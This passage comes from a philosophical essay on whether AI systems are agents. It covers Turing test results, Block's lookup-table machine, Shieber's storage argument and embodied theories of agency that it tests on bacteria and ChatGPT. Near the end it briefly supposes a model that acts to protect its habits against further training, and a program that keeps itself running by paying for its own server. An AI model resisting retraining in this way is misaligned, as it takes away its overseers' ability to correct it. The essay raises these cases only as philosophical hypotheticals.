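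Jones and Bergen think stylistic tricks cannot fully explain the models' success, because a winning machine must seem more human than at least half of the people it competes with. That would be a strong argument if this were a mathematics contest, but people often judge the Turing test by style, so a stylistic trick might be enough to beat most humans. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the underlying model, so style made a large difference. But slang alone would not have let ELIZA discuss a stranger's coursework for 15 minutes. The persona worked because the model could already keep up a conversation on almost any subject.

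### What a pass shows about agency

If passing the Turing test is sufficient for agency, then GPT-4.5 with its persona is an agent. One objection is that the researchers supplied both the goal and the character. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an actor also gets her part from someone else, and acting is still something she does. But the actor has her own reasons for taking the part, such as wanting the money, and they explain why she goes on stage. Someone who doubts GPT-4.5's agency wants to know whether it has anything comparable behind its persona, but the interrogators only talked to the persona.

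Jones and Bergen defend the use of a persona by arguing that every AI system needs some instructions, as ELIZA did, and that engineers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. These are good reasons to say that GPT-4.5 passed, but they do not help show that passing is sufficient for agency, because a model with a built-in persona would raise the same doubt.

A bigger problem is that the result depends on the interrogator. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 42% of its games against online participants and 28% against undergraduates, and only the second figure is significantly below half. By the standard of indistinguishability, the model therefore passed with one group and failed with the other, although its prompts differed only in background details. The undergraduates may have done better because they could ask a fellow student about campus lunch spots. It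 would be very strange if GPT-4.5's status as an agent depended on its interrogator's local knowledge. Ideal interrogators would not remove every difficulty either, since Ned Block imagined a machine that could satisfy any interrogator by looking up its replies in a stored table.

Passing the Turing test is not necessary for agency, as the case of dogs showed, and Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail it. The human witnesses in the experiment were also agents, yet they lost 185 of their 254 games against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

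A pass is good evidence of some capacities that agents use. The witness has to interpret unscripted messages, remember what it said a minute ago, and choose replies that suit both the question and the character, none of which a thermostat can do. Whether a pass is also evidence of pursuing a goal depends on what the witness would have done under other instructions, as in the causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed. If the prompt had told GPT-4.5 to convince the interrogator that it was a machine, and it had changed its replies accordingly, that would have been better evidence of pursuing a goal than any number of passes.

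The games without the persona come closer to such a test. In them, the prompt gave GPT-4.5 the goal and left it to work out how to achieve it. It won 36% of its games, which was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group, and ELIZA had no representation of the goal. Jones and Bergen infer that even very capable models could not easily work out for themselves what would seem human. This may be the paper's most informative result about agency, because choosing means to an end is much of what agents do, and the persona GPT-4.5 succeeded with came from the researchers. But OpenAI trains its models to write like helpful assistants, and GPT-4.5 might have failed because it could not drop the habit, even if it represented the goal perfectly well.

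Calling GPT-4.5's replies lies cannot establish that it is an agent. Jones told UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the test "is a game about lying for the models". Lying in the ordinary sense requires an intention to deceive, so if the models literally lied, they were agents. But the experiment shows only that interrogators came away with a false belief, which a mirage can also cause without lying. One would have to know whether GPT-4.5 has intentions before one could tell whether it lied.

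### Turing on the observer's part

All of this treats the interrogator as a rather unreliable instrument for detecting something in the machine. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing saw it differently. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by its properties. He then described an early version of his game, in which someone plays chess against both a person and a "paper machine", which is another person following written rules as a computer would. Turing had tried something like this and thought the player might find it hard to tell the two apart.

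Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, takes Turing to mean that intelligence is response-dependent, so that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it strikes observers. Many philosophers think red is also response-dependent, in that being red involves looking red to people with normal sight in normal light. On Proudfoot's reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The words "in the actual world" exclude machines like Block's, which are logically possible but which nobody could build.

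This reading explains why Turing hid two contestants, required one to deceive, and counted the interrogator's mistakes, when he could have measured the machine's behaviour by setting it a series of tasks. Proudfoot adds that the game guards against the human tendency to anthropomorphise. Interrogators want to avoid the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person, and any remaining tendency to anthropomorphise should affect both contestants equally.

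This criterion, however, treats being mistaken for a human as the sign of appearing intelligent, and the experiment gives reason to doubt that. Interrogators who judged ELIZA human because it was rude, or a witness human because it was ignorant, were not responding to apparent intelligence. GPT-4.5 has also not fully met Turing's own standard, since nobody measured how often the same interrogators would mistake a man for a woman.

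Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent but distinguishes two versions of the idea. If intelligence is like red, having it just means producing the right response in the right observers. If it is like water, the response only helps us identify examples of it. People first identified water as the clear, tasteless liquid in rivers, but what makes something water is its chemical structure, H₂O. A liquid with a different structure would not be water, even if it looked and tasted the same.

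Wheeler thinks Proudfoot is committed to the first version and that Turing held the second. He argues partly from Turing's treatment of experts. Turing believed that people stop seeing intelligence in a machine once they understand how it works, so he excluded experts on machines as interrogators. He plainly thought such experts could be mistaken. On the first version, their mistake is merely to disagree with people who know less, which is hard to accept, whereas on the second they can be wrong about a real fact, the kind of computation that underlies intelligence. Wheeler also thinks the first version may be circular, because an interrogator's judgement is itself an exercise of intelligence.

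### Could agency work the same way?

Turing came close to applying his idea to agency when he discussed Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could not originate anything. He replied that machines often surprised him, though he admitted this was sometimes because he had calculated carelessly. Surprise counts for more when a machine does something interesting that its teacher had not taught it. Turing was inclined to say that such a machine had originated something, as one would of a pupil. Proudfoot uses this to construct a second criterion, under which a computer is the ultimate origin of its actions if it appears so to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience.

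The interrogators in San Diego were not teaching GPT-4.5 anything, so their verdicts do not bear directly on this criterion. By Turing's standard, a user who spends weeks correcting a system's work would be a better judge than a stranger who talks to it for five minutes.

Treating agency as response-dependent has some appeal, and Wheeler notes that Dennett's account of belief, which rests on successful prediction, already has this form. But the comparison with red is hard to sustain, because the moving shapes in Heider and Simmel's film looked like agents to ordinary viewers in good conditions, and they were only shapes. One could reply that the conditions were not good because the viewers did not know how the film was made, but a criterion that requires observers to know how something works is no longer thin. And if judging is an action, as it plausibly is when someone is settling a question,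 then an account of agency in terms of observers' judgements presupposes agency, much as Wheeler fears that such an account of intelligence would presuppose intelligence.

The comparison with water avoids both difficulties. People would start from the cases that strike them as agents, such as other people, dogs and perhaps a convincing chatbot, and then investigate what those cases have in common. They could withdraw a judgement if they found nothing suitable inside, as Wong expects they would. The Turing test would then identify candidates for agency, and their make-up would settle whether they are agents. GPT-4.5 might turn out only to resemble one. To find out, one would need to know what makes something an agent, as being H₂O makes something water. For intelligence, Wheeler suggests a pattern of computation, which a machine could share with a human. This proposal does not simply carry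 over to agency. Those who think agency requires a living body would expect to find metabolism instead, and an interrogator could not learn from any conversation, however long, whether a witness has that.

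## The machine that answers from a stored table

An interrogator might not be able to tell whether a witness works out its replies. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test by looking up every reply in a store of prepared conversations.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block begins by making the behavioural criterion harder to meet. The ordinary Turing test depends on how gullible the judge is, and a machine could pass it by luck. To avoid both problems, he removes the judge and requires the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make.

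### How the machine works

English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so many of them in an hour, so only finitely many conversations could take place in that time. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her at a teletype to answer silly questions. The machine then works as follows:

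1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. Suppose the interrogator asks "Do you like gardening?" and the machine answers "Only when it's dry." If the interrogator then asks "What do you do when it rains?", the machine searches only the stored conversations that begin with those three lines, so its reply fits what came before. Block also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers write a single reply for each point a conversation could reach. This is very close to Russell and Norvig's agent function written out in full, with an output for every possible sequence of inputs.

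The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types, as an intelligent speaker would.
2. The machine only matches strings and copies out the next one, and nothing that works in this way is intelligent.
3. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Psychologism is weaker than John Searle's claim, in his Chinese room argument, that manipulating symbols is never enough for understanding.

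Replacing "intelligent" with "an agent" turns this into an argument about agency, but makes the second premise easier to reject. A thermostat does even less than the table machine, so anyone who counts the thermostat as an agent can count the machine as one too. The argument has more force against people who think passing the test is sufficient for agency because a witness that converses well must be deciding what to say. The economical version of the machine never has more than one reply to choose from.

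A stricter behavioural test would not exclude the machine. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only finitely many stimuli in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every possible sensory history and store a suitable movement for each. A robot with this table would behave as a person would in any situation. It would adapt when its actions stopped having their usual effects, as Kenton and colleagues' causal test requires, because the table would cover those situations. It would also get the same score for goal-directedness as the person, since MacDermott and colleagues' measure depends only on which choices a system makes in which circumstances.

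### The size of the table

A string of 1,000 characters is about 200 words, or a minute of speech. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of such strings is

50¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁶⁹⁹.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could hold a trillion strings, almost none of the table would fit. Most of these strings are gibberish, but the machine needs replies to them too, because interrogators sometimes type gibberish. Covering only ordinary English would still leave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰¹. This follows from Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of likely texts. For a full hour, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, based on 100 sentences of 20 words each.

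He replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, including machines that nobody could build. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes the response of Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot that the objection matters only if Turing meant to define thinking. They find no sign that he did, and think he claimed only that a machine that did well in the game would in fact think.

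The Turing test can therefore still serve as evidence about actual machines because of the table's size. But the size does not help someone who offers a thin conception of agency as a definition, because a definition must also be correct about possible machines.

### What a real pass rules out

Even if nobody could build the full table, a small one might still produce a few good replies. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) grants that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a machine that passes repeatedly is almost certainly not using a table.

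He borrows the interactive proof from computer science. Suppose a woman claims she can tell two brands of tea apart by taste. For each cup, you toss a coin to decide which brand to pour, keep the result secret, and ask her to name the brand. If she is guessing, her chance of being right about k cups in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 cups. The remaining doubt soon becomes negligible, though it never disappears, so this is not a proof in the mathematician's sense.

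Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation in three steps:

1. **From a sample to a capacity.** The interrogator picks k series of remarks at random from all possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. If it could handle less than half of all possible series, the chance of this happening would be below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 series and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.
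2. **From a capacity to storage.** A table that covers half of all possible series must be half the size of the full table. Its size therefore still grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.
3. **From storage to physics.** Shieber calculates that the universe could store at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that large would run out after about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ characters of English, which he puts at 670. They take less than a minute to say.

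Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover only about 800 words, or four minutes, of conversation. Shieber's later calculations in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) shorten the limit to about 27 seconds by allowing for the time signals need to cross such a large machine. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

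This argument is convincing about the full table, but it assumes that interrogators choose at random from all possible questions. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment mostly made small talk, and a machine prepared for small talk could manage with far less storage. Block similarly suggested that, because people misread questions and get bored, a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a few stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber recognises the problem of the "cooked demo", in which the interrogator asks only what the machine's makers have prepared for. A successful transcript should therefore convince only the person who chose the questions.

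Dennett had suggested to Block that the behavioural criterion could also require a machine to avoid this exponential explosion. Block answered that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, and that anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. Shieber accepts the condition but argues that conversation can test for it. If he is right, behaviour can be strong evidence about a system's make-up, even for someone with a thick conception of agency. He claims only that Block's machine is no practical reason to doubt that the test is sufficient for intelligence, not that he has shown it to be sufficient.

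### The people who compiled the table

Someone might reply that the conversation shows the intelligence of whoever compiled the table, and Block agrees. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they don't show how well he plays. A pass would then be evidence that somebody intelligent contributed to the conversation, but not that the machine is intelligent.

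The programmers were also agents, and they acted when they wrote each reply. But they may have written it years before anyone asked the question, and nothing the interrogator types reaches them. Block's machine is therefore unlike a two-way radio, because nobody is at the other end hearing the questions and answering them.

Block's objection concerns how little processing takes place between the question and the reply, and it does not depend on the machine having programmers. He notes that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

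McDermott offers a different argument that does not appeal to the programmers. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. Automatic optimisation rules could turn it into a table that gives the same replies. McDermott argues that if we grant mental states to the original program, we should grant them to the table too. This would save even the definition, because the table would no longer be a clear case of sensible conversation without intelligence.

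But rules that preserve a program's replies need not preserve its other properties. If a printed table of answers replaced a program that multiplies, the table would not multiply anything. Someone who thinks that mental states depend on processing can similarly argue that the table of replies has none. McDermott does show that the machine's lack of intelligence is a substantive assumption, which a defender of a purely behavioural definition can reject.

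### Does the objection reach language models?

Nobody wrote a language model's replies in advance, but engineers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing, so one might suspect it of looking things up. It cannot contain Block's table. LLaMA-3.1-405B, which interrogators could not reliably tell from a person when it used a persona, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits. By Shieber's reasoning, a table of that size would run out after

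log₂ (6.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 43

characters of English, or about nine words. Jones and Bergen's games typically lasted about four minutes.

Language models memorise some text, and can recite famous poems and speeches that appeared many times in their training data. A new reply could also differ from a memorised sentence only in a name or a date. The calculation therefore rules out a complete table, but not a large stock of fragments with some rules for adapting them.

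A model that replies sensibly to far more remarks than it can store has to use patterns that many conversations share, which the table machine never does. But this alone is a low standard, since ELIZA also answers remarks that its programmer never thought of, by picking out keywords and swapping "you" and "I". Block says that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps including abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he cannot say much more about it. Evidence that a model contains a world model, an internal representation of how an environment changes, would be a better sign of richness than the size of its vocabulary. Block's objection is therefore a reason not to infer agency from a language model's conversation alone, but it does not show that the model works anything like the table.

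### Studying behaviour and architecture together

Wong's proposal for studying artificial agency suits this problem, although it was not a reply to Block. Wong finds fault with using either the behavioural or the architectural approach alone, and recommends combining them. The table machine would do well on behavioural tests, but researchers who examined its architecture would have good reason to withdraw any judgement that it was an agent.

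Wong applies the method to ChatGPT. Part of ChatGPT's training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which resembles how people teach children and animals and might give the system goals of its own. But ChatGPT did poorly on visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning, including François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In humans and other animals, general abilities rest on more specific ones, so Wong is sceptical of a system that converses fluently but reasons poorly.

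That ground is now much weaker because later models, such as OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, did much better on the first version of Chollet's puzzles. Solving puzzles is also behaviour, and a large enough table could contain the solutions. Narrower tests make some explanations of a system's success less likely, but researchers still need to know how the system works.

Judging systems by their architecture carries the opposite risk of rejecting any system that is not built like a human. Block imagines Martians whose journal articles and films are as good as ours, but whose minds work very differently. He thinks denying their intelligence would be chauvinistic. One can therefore disqualify a particular mechanism, such as the table, without requiring all agents to share another one. Block also doubts that unintelligent machines able to pass the test would have anything interesting in common,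 so researchers may have to judge each design separately. For language models, that means explaining how training produces their observed abilities, which Wong thought nobody yet understood well.

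## A bacterium and ChatGPT under theories of the living body

Some theorists would deny that a language model is an agent even if researchers could explain exactly how it works out its replies and found the processing rich enough to satisfy Block. They hold that an agent keeps itself in existence through what it does. On this view, a bacterium swimming towards sugar is an agent and ChatGPT is not.

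Biology has no settled theory that could decide the matter. The John Templeton Foundation (2023), an American charity that funds research, calls agency a general characteristic of living organisms but acknowledges that no account of what it is or how it arises is widely accepted. Its report describes a film from the late 1950s in which a neutrophil, a kind of immune cell, chases a zigzagging bacterium among red blood cells and finally engulfs it. The chase looks purposeful, but so did the movements of Heider and Simmel's geometrical figures. A theory of the living body therefore can't rely on appearances alone.

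### How E. coli finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, long filaments on its surface. When they turn counter-clockwise, it "runs" in a roughly straight line. When they briefly turn clockwise, it "tumbles" and ends up facing in a more or less random direction. As Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) explain in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, the bacterium compares the present concentration of an attractant, such as a sugar, with the concentration a moment earlier. If the concentration is rising, it keeps running; otherwise it tumbles and runs in a new direction. It therefore drifts towards the sugar without steering towards it, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

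The comparison requires a short chemical memory but no map. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that the bacterium receives only a series of rising and falling intensities and has no access to its own movement through space.

Finding sugar matters to the bacterium because its parts constantly break down, and it needs matter and energy from its surroundings to rebuild them, including the membrane that holds it together. If it goes too long without these supplies, it falls apart. A thermostat, by contrast, lasts just as long whether or not it keeps the room warm.

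It is less obvious that the bacterium's swimming responds to these needs. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it can. Some mutants no longer approached a chemical but could still feed on it. He concluded that metabolism builds the sensors and motors but does not influence them from moment to moment. But in later experiments *E. coli* swam towards glycerol, a nutrient that had not attracted it in Adler's experiments, and did so only when it could use oxygen. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant stops the bacterium from approaching it.

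Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, reports evidence that *E. coli* uses both kinds of mechanism and suggests why this might be useful. He compared simulated bacteria that acted to keep the food around them at a fixed level with others that responded only to the state of their metabolism. Each kind died in some conditions it could have survived. Bacteria that switched between the two strategies survived in more conditions than any of the others.

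This research matters to theories of the living body. A bacterium that follows a chemical it cannot eat is a little like a thermostat that turns off the heating because a warm hand is covering its sensor. Barandiaran and colleagues use a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism as their example of an agent. They leave open how to classify useful behaviour that works independently of the rest of the organism, as a reflex does. If Adler had been entirely right that chemotaxis in *E. coli* is independent of metabolism, *E. coli* would have been a doubtful case of agency.

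### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran and colleagues take it as common ground that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. From this they derive three conditions that they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. An office worker can group a pen, a lamp and a computer as a "workplace", but nothing about these objects makes them one system. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. The bacterium avoids this regress because its metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism together. If this is right, Abel and colleagues are mistaken to think that someone always has to choose where an agent ends.

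Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is a source of what happens between it and its environment. This cannot mean that it supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still acting. Nor can one read it off from how the agent moves. Someone diving from a cliff and someone falling off it travel through the air in much the same way, apart from a split second at the edge. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment and Q for the set of conditions:

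dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is among the conditions in Q

In the first two equations, the agent and the environment each change in ways that depend on both, so neither has a special role. The last equation adds the asymmetry, because for some period T the agent's own state alters one of the conditions, p. The diver uses her leg muscles to leave solid ground, and gravity then pulls her down. The bacterium alters its conditions when it reverses its flagella.

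Barandiaran and colleagues admit that whoever builds the model often chooses what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable. This brings back some of the dependence on an observer that the individuality condition was meant to remove.

The normativity condition requires the agent to regulate its behaviour by norms of its own. A system can fail to meet a norm, so the laws of physics are not norms for a planet, which cannot fail to obey them. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they are not actions because they are not guided by any goal. The bacterium's norms come from its need to keep rebuilding itself, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it whether or not anyone observes it.

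Barandiaran and colleagues show how the conditions work together by applying them to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

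Only the bacterium is an agent in the interaction described. The kitten benefits from the warmth, but its mother acts to provide it.

In their full definition, Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on others and helps to sustain others. Any of these processes would run down if cut off from the network. The network also adjusts how it interacts with the environment in ways that help to maintain it. Barandiaran and colleagues think living things are agents because living things need to make such adjustments. But the definition does not mention cells, and they do not consider life necessary for agency, because other networks might have the same organisation. Their main candidate is a person's habits, which survive only through practice. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells,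 simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

The definition counts a change as adaptive only if it contributes to maintaining the system. Read literally, this implies that a bacterium swimming towards a useless chemical is not acting at all, rather than acting badly. Barandiaran and colleagues cannot intend this, since they insist that agents can fail. They presumably mean that adaptive changes usually help to maintain the system.

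### ChatGPT under the same conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and find that it lacks individuality, because it depends on people and their equipment for its existence and upkeep. It is even unclear whether the system is the text passing through the model, the fixed mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which could run any other program just as readily. Nothing ChatGPT does distinguishes one of these as itself.

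ChatGPT also lacks norms of its own, because a wrong answer does it no harm, whereas a bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve. During training, engineers use a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from a target, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Barandiaran and Almendros regard this standard as wholly external to the model. They grant, however, that ChatGPT's output is "purpose-structured", since the model learned from text written by people with purposes.

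As further evidence that ChatGPT has no norms, they mention that it can often find its own mistakes when asked but never notices them unprompted. This evidence is weaker now, because models trained to reason step by step often correct themselves partway through a problem. But their point that ChatGPT has nothing to lose does not depend on it.

Their verdict on interactional asymmetry is mixed. A prompt starts the model, which then produces the next word passively. But each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly shapes the conditions that determine its later output.

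Engineers can strengthen this effect. The revised version of the paper, from 2025, takes account of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and discusses five ways of making a language model more like an agent: external memory, planning, evaluation of its own output, tools, and cooperation with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. They accept that such additions make a language model more of a source of its own behaviour, but they still deny that it is an agent, because it has neither individuality nor norms of its own. Their position is consistent, since Leonard's notes help him because he already wants something, and a notebook would not make a system that wants nothing start to want something. But calling a language agent reactive is not very informative when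 it works for hours without a new prompt, so their case now rests almost entirely on individuality and normativity.

They propose that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can take part in a conversation. An automaton can do a great deal without supervision, but it cannot define its own identity or norms. They call translating a letter an action when a person does it and an operation when ChatGPT does it. They also call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", because it lets people converse with a vast written record. Users imagine a conversation partner, much as someone might imagine talking to an absent friend, except that ChatGPT's replies come from outside the user's mind.

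Barandiaran and Almendros also say that language models are embodied in unusual ways. Their textual embodiment is the body of writing they learned from, which carries traces of human experience. Their computational embodiment is the machinery and energy they run on, which depend on mines and supply chains. Neither is a body in any of the three senses that matter to the debate about agency, because ChatGPT does not sense or move with its training text and does not repair its data centres. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that they are using the word "embodied" in a very different sense from the usual one. They want to show how much of ChatGPT's ability comes from other people's lives and work, which is why they describe it as collective intelligence without agency.

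### Goals that come from outside

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches a similar verdict but goes further. He is a biologist and philosopher who thinks that no algorithm can be an agent, even one that controls a robot. He gives three reasons:

- Organisms manufacture themselves, so their first goal, to go on living, is their own. An algorithm gets its goals from somebody else and "always acts on behalf of an agent".
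- A program can move from one computer to another unchanged. In an organism, anything resembling software is inseparable from the physical body. Jaeger calls this inseparability embodiment.
- Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and it is often unclear what the problem is. Algorithms live in a "small world" of well-defined data and instructions.

Jaeger's argument about small worlds is the least convincing. He says algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity, yet GPT-4.5 kept up unscripted small talk well enough to seem more human than the people it competed with. He could call this mimicry, but then his argument would no longer rest on something algorithms cannot do.

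*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) also uses the bacterium as its example of basic agency. It defines agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and adopts Floridi and Sanders's requirements of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Floridi counts ChatGPT as an agent. Formosa and colleagues disagree because they require an agent's objectives to be its own, and they think current AI systems merely optimise objectives set by people. They attribute this idea of self-defined goals to Dennett, which seems wrong, since Dennett is willing to count a thermostat as a minimal case.

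Unlike Jaeger, Formosa and colleagues do not tie agency to living matter. They allow for future artificial agents, including some with limited moral agency, and do not think these would have to be conscious. Jaeger considers agency nearly impossible for artificial systems of the present algorithmic kind, and predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

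Both arguments rely heavily on where goals come from. This is a problem because the bacterium did not choose its goals either, and seeks sugar because of natural selection. A bacterium that a biologist engineered to swim towards a pollutant would still be acting, even if the biologist was using it for her own ends. So it does not help to reply that natural selection, unlike a programmer, has no ends for the bacterium to serve.

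Formosa and colleagues liken AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values others have imposed on them. Such people may lack full autonomy, but they obviously act. The comparison therefore also counts against Formosa and colleagues' own view, since imposed goals are a better reason to deny a system autonomy than to deny it agency.

Barandiaran and colleagues have a better version of the argument. They accept that many human norms come from society, as long as the individual internalises them and is affected by meeting them or failing to. A child learns table manners from her parents, but she herself feels embarrassed when she forgets them. The test is whether anything is at stake for the system now, and this still separates a bacterium, whose failures can kill it, from a language model.

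Training does not give the model stakes, even though every error leads to a change in it, because the training algorithm makes that change and the model does nothing to keep itself one way rather than another. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency. Kenton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, finding that a trained program is generally not an agent because it no longer adapts. A model that acted to protect its habits against further training would be a much harder case. Its norms would have come from training, but it would be maintaining a pattern of its own, as people do with their habits.

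### The functionalist reply

Functionalists would say this emphasis is misplaced. They define a mental state by the role it plays in relation to a system's inputs, outputs and other states. For example, a woman reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and takes one. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that a language model can make the same inference. It cannot see the sky, but someone who learns about the rain from a newspaper doesn't need to see it either. It has no hand to pick up the umbrella, but it can tell someone else to take one. If agency consists in acting on representations of the world and of what one wants, there seems to be no reason to require a metabolism.

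Barandiaran and Almendros answer that this makes it too easy to count as an agent, because an output is not always an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, whereas being blown towards it by the wind is an event. This is true, but functionalists can draw the same distinction: a desire caused the cyclist to reach for the bicycle, but no desire of hers caused the wind to blow. They still face the problem of deviant causal chains, in which a desire causes a movement that is not an action. Requiring a living body does not solve this problem either, since Davidson's climber is alive when his desire to let go of another man unnerves him and makes his hand slip.

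The embodied theorist does better to ask what makes something a desire. Functionalists need to explain why the woman's inference serves a purpose of hers, while a language model's identical inference might only continue a text. One explanation is self-maintenance, since she will be cold and wet without the umbrella, and that is bad for her.

Like functionalists, Barandiaran and colleagues define agency by organisation and do not think carbon or cells matter in themselves. The two sides disagree about whether the organisation that matters is the kind that draws inferences or the kind that maintains itself. Jaeger, by contrast, ties agency to living matter, so the functionalist objection has most force against him.

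Suppose a woman's body never needs food or repair, and she spends her days writing poems. Few people would deny that she acts. If she does, biological self-production may not be what makes her writing an action, even if it explains how anything on Earth first came to have goals. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that her life as a poet still needs upkeep, since she would lose it if she stopped writing. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar point about themselves when they say that they struggle to write their lines correctly because they identify as philosophers.

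This reply explains a good deal of human life, but it works less well when people change. A man who gives up smoking after 30 years is acting, yet he destroys one of his most firmly established habits. He could be preserving a different pattern, such as looking after his family, but some such pattern can nearly always be found, so it is hard to see what action would fail the requirement. The neutrophil raises a related difficulty, because its chase protects the body it belongs to and perhaps not the cell itself. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents nested inside one another, with the immune system as one level, but then somebody has to decide which level's norms to apply.

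### Simulated and artificial organisms

Egbert and colleagues built a simulation that comes close to meeting the definition, in which bacteria move around a square containing food. Each bacterium has a very simple metabolism that uses energy and material from its surroundings to make a catalyst. The catalyst speeds up its own production but also decays, so it disappears if the energy and material run out. The bacterium has no separate sensor for food. Its chance of tumbling rises with the amount of catalyst, so it runs when it is short of food and tumbles roughly in place when it has plenty. This is enough to bring it to food and keep it there.

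It is hard to say whether such a bacterium has norms of its own. In Egbert's later model, starvation follows from the simulated chemistry, but he added a rule that a bacterium with too much catalyst bursts. Without that rule, growing as fast as possible would always be the best strategy. The norm against overeating therefore came from Egbert. He also chose how quickly the catalyst decays, whereas a real cell breaks down without anyone making it do so.

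A defender of the simulated bacterium could reply that real cells did not choose the laws of chemistry either. In the simulated world, the bacterium's survival depends on what it does. Jaeger would point out that the computer running the simulation is unaffected when the bacterium dies, but that shows only that the computer is not the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues hope that researchers will one day use their definition to test whether anything in a simulation operates as an agent, so they do not seem to rule out simulated agents. They say that a process must tend to "run down" outside its network, but not whether it must do so physically.

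An artificial system might also maintain itself outside a simulation. Suppose a program does paid work and uses the income to pay for the server it runs on. If the server, the work or the income stopped, the others would soon stop too. The program depends on chips it did not make, just as the bacterium depends on sugar it did not make. If the program also changed its line of work when its income fell, it would arguably meet Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. Jaeger would still reject it, because somebody wrote the program and it could run on any other computer.

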